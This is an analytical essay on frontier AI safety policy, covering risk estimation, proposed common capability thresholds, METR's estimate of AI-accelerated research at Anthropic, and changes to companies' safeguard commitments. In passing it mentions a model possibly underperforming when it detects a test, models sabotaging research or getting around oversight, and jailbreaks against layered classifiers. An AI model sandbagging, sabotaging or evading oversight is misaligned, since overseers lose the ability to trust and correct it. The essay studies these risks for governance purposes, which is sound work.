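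The likelihood estimate is simpler too. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the assessor multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Three judgments are much easier to collect than 50. But the third covers all four steps of the hospital attack, so the assessor still has to think about how those steps are connected, without recording the connections separately.

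Bands reflect weak evidence more accurately, but they make a limit harder to apply. If the tolerance is 1 in 5,000 a year and the assessor chooses the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, nobody can say whether the model complies. A standard that used bands would have to place its limits at their edges, and developers would argue about borderline cases. The two methods would work better together, with assessors using the broad one to find the dangers and the detailed one to estimate the few that matter most.

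### The objection that the numbers are falsely precise

A risk estimate produced by multiplying a dozen guesses is still a guess. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were sceptical about adding detail to risk models when the data are poor. A detailed model can give "a false sense of accuracy" even though small changes in assumptions that nobody can check would greatly change its result. Because of an official-looking estimate of 0.8 per cent, a board or regulator could also approve an AI model that they would have questioned if the developer had said it was unsure.

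There is also no good way to test the risk estimates against experience. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes in these risk models have not happened. The estimates also tend to be lower bounds, because any set of scenarios covers only part of what could go wrong. A lower bound can show that an AI model is too dangerous, but a developer has to show that the risk is within the tolerance, and a lower bound cannot establish that.

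Campos and colleagues give SaferAI's usual reply that developers have already accepted some level of risk by choosing their safeguards, whether or not they state it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) attempts to estimate the expected harm implied by companies' cyber thresholds, but uses its own illustrative inputs.

The reply is right that developers have made a decision, but wrong if it means that every threshold contains a hidden estimate. In the hospital example, a threshold set at the point where a model raises break-ins to 90 per cent could mean 8 extra deaths a year or 95, depending on how much the model helps with the later steps. A company with such a threshold may never have considered which figure is closer to the truth. The threshold hides this gap in the company's knowledge, whereas a written risk model would at least show outsiders where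 the gap is and what to test next.

A numerical estimate, unlike a word such as "significant", can also be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times the baseline damage and later surveys find no change, the modelers have to explain the discrepancy. Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyber tasks. This would test the estimates for individual steps even if nobody can test the total. The approach is less useful for biological weapons, because attacks are rare and the trials are difficult to run.

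Defenders of the method also cite precedent. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier pilot that linked one benchmark to one risk factor, notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission successfully uses expert elicitation to estimate power plant risks. The cyber experts' task was harder because they had to imagine criminals using an AI system that did not yet exist.

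The risk of false precision is a good reason not to let a single figure decide a release, but a weak reason to avoid making the estimate at all. A standard could partly address the problem by comparing the tolerance with the top of the estimated range instead of the middle, so that greater uncertainty would make the tolerance harder to meet. If a developer's tolerance is 10 expected deaths a year, and its experts give a best guess of 6 and a plausible maximum of 40, the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards or find evidence that lowers the maximum.

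That rule would also reward overconfidence, since a developer could pass by choosing experts who give narrow ranges. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts gave lower totals and narrower ranges than the humans, and they were far cheaper. Someone other than the developer would have to choose the experts, or at least approve the selection method.

Some uses of risk models need much less accuracy. Two models' estimates of yearly damage may differ tenfold while both show that protecting hospitals from break-ins would save more lives than faster recovery afterwards. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such agreement may matter more for decisions than the absolute figures. A standard could already require developers to publish the risk model behind each capability threshold, so that others can check whether the safeguards address the steps that matter. It would not yet have to treat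 the total risk estimate as proof that the AI model is within the tolerance.

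## A common minimum threshold for all developers

If every developer published the risk model behind its thresholds, outsiders could compare them, but each developer would still choose its own limit. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed common floors, which are minimum thresholds with a shared procedure for measuring them, for the three dangers that the leading companies track: cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. Any company could still set a stricter threshold.

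One company's caution does little good on its own. A criminal whom one model refuses to help can try another, and Google DeepMind concedes in its framework that its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. A company with strict limits may also lose business to a rival with lax ones and feel pressure to loosen them. But companies could start to treat a common minimum as the most that anyone can ask of them, so its level matters a great deal. Anterola and colleagues proposed specific triggers for cyberattacks and AI research, and concluded that nobody could yet set one for biology.

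### Estimating the harm from cyberattacks

The cyber estimate multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, as in the earlier hospital example. It covers ten types of attack, from mass phishing to the compromise of a whole country's systems, and starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues assume that a new model leads to some extra attacks of each type. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 10 per cent more attempts than the current 50,000 a year. If 60 per cent of the extra 5,000 attempts succeed and each success does $4 million of damage, the added harm is $12 billion a year (5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million). Across all ten types, they estimate that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it online.

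They multiply this figure by a factor for how the developer releases the model.

| Who can use the model | Release factor | Estimated extra harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, online | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, online with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

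Some factors are ranges because they depend on the attacker. Vetting keeps out most amateurs, but a government's hackers can pose as a legitimate business. The paper compares the results with $1 billion a year. It takes that figure from US state laws, which apply it to a single incident. To get below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what they would have with unrestricted public access.

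Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that these inputs are weak. They chose the release factors themselves and cite no source for them. They adjusted the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, a total that could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate leaves out the help that the same model gives defenders. They are confident in only one result, that unrestricted public access would cause more than $1 billion of harm a year. They calculate that about $18 billion of harm would remain even if better defences cancelled out all the extra phishing, fraud and simple malware.

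Nearly all of that $18 billion depends on the 60 per cent success rate, which comes from a simulated network. The paper also estimates the rate step by step and gets 8.4 per cent. With that figure, the remainder falls to about $2.8 billion. If cybercrime also costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion, it falls further, to about $0.55 billion. The result holds under any one of these changes but not under all three together.

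The estimate is also too low because it counts extra attacks but not improvements in the attacks that criminals already carry out. If the existing 50,000 ransomware attempts also succeeded 60 per cent of the time, instead of the assumed 50 per cent, that alone would add $20 billion.

### Completing a simulated attack

Anterola and colleagues do not use the harm estimate to set their trigger. It would be a poor basis for one, because the estimate would be $49.9 billion even for a model that always failed their proposed test. Taken at face value, their figures would justify strict safeguards on models well below the minimum threshold.

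The test, which the UK AI Security Institute has used to evaluate models, is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model reaches the minimum threshold if it completes all 32 steps in at least one attempt, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. The developer must then apply enhanced safeguards.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
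| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

In an earlier evaluation, Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 runs. The average of 22 steps probably comes from that evaluation, since if six runs had been completed, the other four would have averaged only seven steps.

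Anterola and colleagues defend this trigger by arguing that no model completed the attack before 2026, so the first completion marks a real change in what models can do. They also think a line between no successes and some is harder to dispute than one at, say, a 5 per cent success rate.

The rule is meant to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the outcome. It uses a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way of calculating which true success rates are consistent with the observed results. The floor applies when the lower end of this interval is above zero, but that happens whenever a model has succeeded even once. With one success in ten attempts, the lower end is about 0.25 per cent. The rule therefore only requires at least one success, so a single lucky run can still decide the outcome.

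How strict the rule is then depends on the number of attempts.

| Model's true success rate | Chance of reaching the floor in 10 attempts | Chance in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

The proposal requires evaluators to fix the number of attempts in advance but doesn't specify the number. Choosing between 10 and 100 attempts is in effect choosing a success rate, and the rule was supposed to avoid arguments over that choice. A developer that wanted to stay below the floor would prefer 10 attempts.

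Ten failures are also weak evidence that a model is safe. The paper lists the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 as below 5 per cent because it failed all ten attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would also fail all ten about one time in nine. A standard could require the developer to show that the rate is below some limit. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 5 per cent, a developer would need 59 attempts without a success. At 100 million tokens each, these would use about 6 billion tokens, a small amount of computation compared with training a frontier model.

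Test results also depend on the token budget. Models completed up to 59 per cent more of the exercise with 100 million tokens than with 10 million, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every attempt in the test might therefore succeed for a criminal who can afford a larger budget. As tokens get cheaper, whoever maintains the standard would have to raise the budget, and some models that had passed would need retesting.

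Anterola and colleagues also outline higher thresholds for models that find and exploit flaws in real software or break into well-defended systems, but give no pass marks for them. These higher thresholds are probably more useful now. The leading models have improved a great deal since April, so the lowest threshold probably applies to all of them and no longer shows which ones need the strongest protection.

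### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

The paper's main evidence that companies need a common threshold is two releases in April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cyber risk under its own framework, added safeguards and started a programme to give trusted users more access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 in the simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it did not require the company to respond. Under the proposed minimum threshold, both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards.

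The comparison leaves out Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. If this counts as access for vetted customers, and OpenAI's release counts as public access with safety filters, the paper's factors give about $33 billion of extra harm a year for GPT-5.5 and $0.3 billion for Mythos Preview. These figures are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them, but they suggest that Anthropic, which had no threshold, was more careful than OpenAI.

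Anthropic was not obliged to be careful. It could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking its main safety policy, and outsiders could not have predicted that it would restrict access. A common minimum threshold would have made restrictions mandatory rather than voluntary, which would matter most for a company under more commercial pressure or with less interest in safety. This argument for a threshold is weaker than the one Anterola and colleagues make, but it is still a good one.

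They also overstate how clear OpenAI's trigger was. OpenAI's threshold refers to automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", not to a score on this exercise, so the company had to decide for itself what its test results meant. A shared test with a fixed pass mark would take that decision away from the developer.

### Why biology has no floor

The companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons are already worded similarly, but this has not produced a threshold that everyone can measure. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that the best models do not already score near the top of, that several organisations have validated, and that covers an attack from beginning to end. They found none that met all three conditions.

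Models already score close to the maximum on some tests of written knowledge. Tests of practical laboratory problem-solving leave more room for improvement, but cover only part of what an attacker would have to do. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering the whole process, but outsiders cannot repeat them. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the level of 2 that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, so chance may explain both the rise and the fall. A model may also have given less help than it could if it detected the test.

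High scores on knowledge tests may mean little if practical skill is the main obstacle. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting the necessary information and a 1 per cent chance of doing the practical work, which gives an overall chance of 0.5 per cent. A model that supplied all the information would only double the overall chance, but one that raised the chance of doing the practical work to 5 per cent would increase the overall chance fivefold. Automated laboratories and specialised biological software may make the practical work more likely to succeed, and Anterola and colleagues think they are already weakening the practical barriers.

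Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened, so researchers have no equivalent of the breach records they use in cybersecurity. They have to ask experts to imagine how an attacker would fare at each stage.

The paper describes a possible future minimum threshold, which a model would reach if experts' estimates implied that it could double the chance of a successful attack, mainly by helping with the practical stages. The calculation would use the 90th percentile of the simulated results, so greater uncertainty would make a model more likely to reach the threshold. Experts have not yet made the estimates for each stage.

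The lack of a reliable harm estimate should not rule out a minimum threshold for biology. The cyber threshold does not depend on one either, since Anterola and colleagues defend it by pointing to a change in what models can do. Biology lacks a shared test, so the most useful next step would be a standard trial with novices. Developers could then agree on a trigger even if experts still disagreed about how many deaths it implied.

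### Five times faster for three months

The worry about automated AI research is that it will speed up the development of more capable AI systems, leaving less time to prepare for all the other dangers. Because automated research does not lead to one particular kind of harm, Anterola and colleagues base their minimum threshold on the speed of progress.

The three leading companies already have thresholds for AI speeding up AI development. Anthropic's applies if progress is, or will be, twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. OpenAI's applies if AI makes a new generation of models possible in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without a figure. The proposed floor is progress at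 least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

Anterola and colleagues argue that a threshold of one extra year of progress matches both Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's. Under Anthropic's, a company that moves at twice its old speed for a year makes two years' progress, one more than usual. Under OpenAI's, a company that moves at five times its old speed for three months makes 15 months' progress, 12 more than usual. The two thresholds match only if "several months" in OpenAI's policy means three. If it means six, OpenAI's threshold allows two extra years of progress.

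An evaluator would measure a company's progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined test score. The evaluator would divide the rise in score between two of the company's best models by the time between their releases, then compare that rate with the company's rate in a fixed earlier period. The period is fixed because a moving one would hide steady acceleration, just as a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in total risk.

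The paper applies this to Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. Opus 4.5 had scored 145 when Anthropic released it 134 days earlier, so the rate of progress was 43.6 points a year. The trend from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 16.4 points a year. Progress was therefore 2.66 times the trend, well short of the floor of five times. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach that floor.

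### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR, an outside evaluator, published an estimate based on much better access. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic over eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

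Progress at twice the earlier rate is far below the proposed floor of five times that rate. Anthropic's scores had been rising at about 1.9 times the earlier rate for a year, which amounts to almost 11 months of extra progress. By the reasoning that Anterola and colleagues use to match the companies' thresholds, the floor represents 12 extra months. Anthropic had therefore made nearly that much extra progress, but its rate was still far below the floor. On 10 November, the company announced that it had met its own threshold.

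The estimate of 1.9 depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. It also depends on access to unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that including Anthropic's internal models raised the figure from about 1.7 to 1.9. The proposed floor would normally use public release dates, so a company could progress faster than its releases indicate, or delay a release to stay below the floor. Anterola and colleagues suggest outside audits if companies do this.

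The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. Anthropic may have benefited from the same training method a year later, in which case its acceleration could be a one-off gain rather than the start of AI improving itself. METR's evaluators had evidence that might help settle this, but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative.

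Anterola and colleagues would apply safeguards whatever causes progress to speed up, because faster progress makes every other risk harder to manage. That is right if the minimum threshold is meant to give society time to adapt. But if it is meant to detect AI improving itself, the cause matters a great deal, because a gain from one new training method would level off, while a self-reinforcing process might not.

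### The objection that the trigger is too late

The proposed measure is backward-looking because the progress that leads to a new model happens before that model can help with research. Progress may therefore already be faster by the time anyone calculates the rate. Anterola and colleagues describe the floor as conservative for this reason and say all companies should be willing to accept it, but a measure that underestimates the danger also gives a later warning.

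Suppose a company releases a model on 1 October, starts progressing at five times the trend rate on 1 January, and releases further models on 1 April and 1 July. In April, its average speed since October is three times the trend rate, because the first three months were normal. It reaches the floor in July, after making 30 months of progress in six months. A company that settled at four times the trend rate would never reach the floor, although it would make four years of progress every year.

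A fivefold acceleration would also require a very large amount of help from AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why researchers have to work much faster even for progress to double. Progress comes partly from using more computation and partly from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and computation keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computation for experiments, and AI does not directly provide it. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers have to work about nine times as fast to triple the pace of algorithmic improvement. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because new ideas get harder to find.

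By the same arithmetic, reaching the proposed floor of five times faster overall progress would require algorithms to improve nine times as fast and researchers to work about 81 times as fast. The model is very simple and its assumptions may not hold at such speeds, but it suggests that a company could hand over most of its research to AI long before reaching the floor. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research.

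The best argument for a high trigger is that the measurements are poor. The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so a floor at twice the trend would have led to an argument over whether Anthropic had reached it, but all of them are below 5. A regulator that intended to halt a company's work would want a result that did not depend on the choice of analysis.

In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Figures in a private version implied a factor of 1.97, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

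Better measurements may not arrive in time to resolve such disputes. The index stays useful only if researchers keep adding tests that the best models cannot yet pass. In the same month as the Anthropic assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

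A standard could use two triggers to reduce this problem. Evidence that the rate of progress had doubled would require an independent investigation, which would do little harm if the alarm were false. Stronger measures would follow if the investigators found that AI was driving the acceleration, even if progress was still well below five times the trend rate. They could look for earlier signs as well as test scores. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming code quality had not changed. A company could easily inflate or reduce its volume of code, so investigators would need access to the work itself and to unreleased models. They would also need the right to share their evidence with a regulator,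 even if the company kept it from the public.

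## Safeguards triggered by a threshold

A threshold protects people only if the developer must act when a model reaches it. Most companies write this duty as a conditional commitment: if a model reaches capability X, safeguards Y must be in place before step Z. Anthropic built its 2023 policy on such commitments because they let a company plan for dangers that do not exist yet. People can agree on what should happen once a model can help make a biological weapon, even if they disagree about when that will be.

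Step Z, the step a company commits not to take until safeguards are in place, is easy to overlook. Suppose a model crosses a threshold in March, halfway through training, and the company needs until September to build adequate filters. If the commitment covers only general release, the company can finish training the model and let its own staff use it before the filters are ready. The company must pause training from March to September if the commitment covers further training.

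### The steps a developer can hold back

A developer can attach safeguards to five steps: training the model further, using it inside the company, releasing it to a few vetted customers, releasing it to everyone, and publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Which safeguards matter depends on the step.

During training, somebody might steal the model, or the model might misbehave while it has access to tools, so the developer needs good security and containment. Once staff start using the model, a malicious employee could misuse it, and a model that does much of the company's research could sabotage that research. Filters on the public product don't prevent either of these. The safety of a limited release depends on vetting the customers, while a general release relies on filters and monitoring. Publishing the weights needs the strongest evidence of safety, because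 anyone can then run the model on their own computers without those filters, and the developer can't take the weights back.

OpenAI's High and Critical levels require safeguards at different stages, according to the rules quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies. A model at the High level needs security controls during development, but its safeguards against misuse have to be ready only before release. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development too, whatever OpenAI plans to do with it.

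Those rules put few limits on staff use of a High model, which matters more as AI does a growing share of research. OpenAI has since added some limits. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements, covers some internal use in relation to the risk that a model gets around human oversight. In the statement *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, adds that the company monitors everything its Astra model does, including its written reasoning. Astra also had to undergo an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, before wider internal use. Such a test could hold back a model even if it is below every capability threshold.

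### Filters, access controls and security

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the safeguards that its member companies use or are researching against three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or do AI research on their own. One common type of safeguard removes dangerous knowledge or abilities from the model. This protection stays with the model wherever it runs, so it is especially relevant to models whose weights are published.

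Other safeguards surround the model. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for four layers of protection against misuse:

- Access controls match the safeguards to the customer, so that a vetted laboratory might get answers that the public cannot.
- Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise dangerous material, check requests and answers as users make them.
- Slower monitoring looks for threats in completed conversations. A cheap model can scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one.
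- A rapid-response procedure closes newly discovered jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

The plans also included measures against theft of the weights, such as requiring more than one person to authorise access and planting fake weights to catch intruders.

If three layers each stopped 90 per cent of dangerous requests independently, only one request in a thousand would get through. But a disguise that fools one classifier may well fool the next, so the developer has to test the layers together. The Frontier Model Forum called such safeguards "nascent" in 2025 and documented their limitations. In February 2026, it still described choosing adequate safeguards against cyberattacks as challenging. Many policies are therefore vague about both the safeguards and the capability that triggers them.

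METR counted how many of the twelve policies contained each of several elements in December 2025.

| Element | Policies with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
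| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Every company promises safeguards, but only six combine capability thresholds with conditions for halting both deployment and development: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These counts do not distinguish firm wording from loose wording. Meta wrote that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk, while xAI described thresholds that it "may utilize".

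Since METR's count, Anthropic has made its promise to pause depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's framework already allowed weaker safeguards if a rival was careless. At most four of the six therefore make a promise that holds regardless of competitors.

### When a rival releases a model without safeguards

Under an exception in section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. It must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as its foundation for managing the most serious risks.

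The argument for the clause is that strict filters do little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 attackers try OpenAI's model, its filters stop 99 per cent of them, and a rival's equally capable model has no filters. If everyone OpenAI turns away goes to the rival, all 1,000 get help. But if only half of those turned away switch, 505 get help. If OpenAI then weakened its filters so that they stopped only 60 per cent of attackers, 700 would get help, although OpenAI would still be far more protective than the rival.

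So the main constraint is the condition about overall risk, which depends on how many attackers would switch, and nobody knows that number. OpenAI makes that assessment itself, while it is losing customers to a less restricted product. The public acknowledgement at least gives outsiders a chance to object. If every company adopted the same clause, one careless release could lead all of them to weaken their safeguards towards those of the least careful developer. A standard could keep the exception but have an independent body decide whether the conditions hold.

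### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic's original policy was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), and defined the early levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

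Anthropic loosened parts of this well before 2026. Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It also dropped a required sixfold safety margin, because Anthropic thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. In March 2025, the company abandoned its promise to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. The 2025 text also allowed Anthropic to delay ASL-3 safeguards if it could not introduce them immediately, provided it took interim steps to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

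Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further by separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table lists both as they stand in version 3.4.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
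| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend equally strong protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection | Show the same for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security |
| AI systems able to commit serious sabotage | Describe their abilities, tendencies and monitoring in regular Risk Reports | Show that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
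| Automated research | Pursue security research, log and analyse AI development, and test models and safeguards | Show that neither outsiders, employees nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will also meet the recommendation for the first and third thresholds. For automated research, the company promises much less than it recommends. It commits to ambitious research into security, but recommends that developers be able to withstand very capable attackers.

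Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, so reaching one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". It argued that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

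Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the danger is contained, in which case Anthropic must match their standard of safety before proceeding. Neither commitment applies in a close race with one careless rival, where the company says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

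In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. A related objection is that if the promise had always depended on rivals, the company could have said so in 2023. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

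"Weakened" is accurate, but "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic published its reasons and a log of the changes. It also deserves some credit for not defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them. But its reasons support a narrower change than the one it made. By its own account, it had introduced ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost, so it could have kept a firm promise for the lower thresholds and made only the higher ones conditional. It also acknowledged that the race it feared had not yet arisen. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and outsiders now have less reason to expect Anthropic to keep such a promise then.

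The later revisions are smaller. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of its governance structure, the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. If a report relies heavily on the argument that rivals already create similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve it. This is a useful check, but both are part of the company that wants to proceed.

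### Adding safeguards when a crossing is uncertain

A developer can add safeguards before it has proof that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic, which activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, describes its general approach to unclear cases as precautionary, meaning that it adds the safeguards when it can't establish whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either.

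Safeguards can be worth adding even if a model probably hasn't crossed a threshold. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that it has, and that safeguards would prevent 50 expected deaths a year if so. Adding the safeguards would prevent 10 expected deaths a year overall. A company that waited until it was more than 50 per cent sure would leave all of that risk in place.

Anthropic developed more accurate classifiers to meet the policy's standard, and some other companies introduced similar ones for biological weapons. These safeguards were a precaution, and it remained unclear whether the models were dangerous. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished. Anthropic concluded that this uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

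Something similar happened with automated research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the relevant threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous Opus. Two weeks later, version 3.0 required regular Risk Reports. A vague threshold can do some good when a precaution taken in one uncertain case becomes routine, as it did here.

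Precaution is easiest when the safeguards impose little burden. Running a classifier uses some computing power and blocks some legitimate biologists, who can apply for an exemption. Protecting a model from the best-funded intelligence agencies might slow the whole company down. A developer that is 20 per cent sure it needs such protection will be much more tempted to wait than one that is equally unsure about needing a classifier, although the possible harm is also much greater. A standard could therefore specify how much doubt is enough to trigger each set of safeguards, so that the company doesn't decide this after seeing how burdensome they are.

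### A threshold met by expectation

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the document Anthropic filed for its share offering. By 2 November 2026, the company was warning that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 10 November, it declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on progress it expected from future models but had not yet seen.

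The policy permits this because the company only has to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress, though progress must also seem likely to accelerate further. In July, Anthropic had revised the threshold to exclude cases where AI keeps progress steady while other sources of improvement run out. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the declaration, stated that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the declaration is about where the company's research is heading.

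Acting on a forecast avoids the delay in measuring past progress. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had identified an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is harder to check, and the company did not name the future models, say how much acceleration it expected, or give a date. Zinner notes that the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment included forecasts for future models.

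The declaration did not require a pause, but it triggered the company's plans for automated research, some of which were already under way. Anthropic had launched its security research projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company finished building an automated system for finding jailbreaks, ahead of a target of 1 January 2027. Other plans include recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. In the filing, the company said it was evaluating the implications and would report further.

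The declaration also left some of Anthropic's duties unclear. Anthropic must commission an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the automated-research threshold, but Anthropic made its declaration without naming a model that had crossed it. On a strict reading, the duty to commission a review may not begin until it names one. The same definition applies to the two commitments to delay, although the commitment that applies if Anthropic has a clear lead also covers a model it will "imminently develop". Anthropic should say whether it thinks it has such a lead and, if not, which competitor is close behind.

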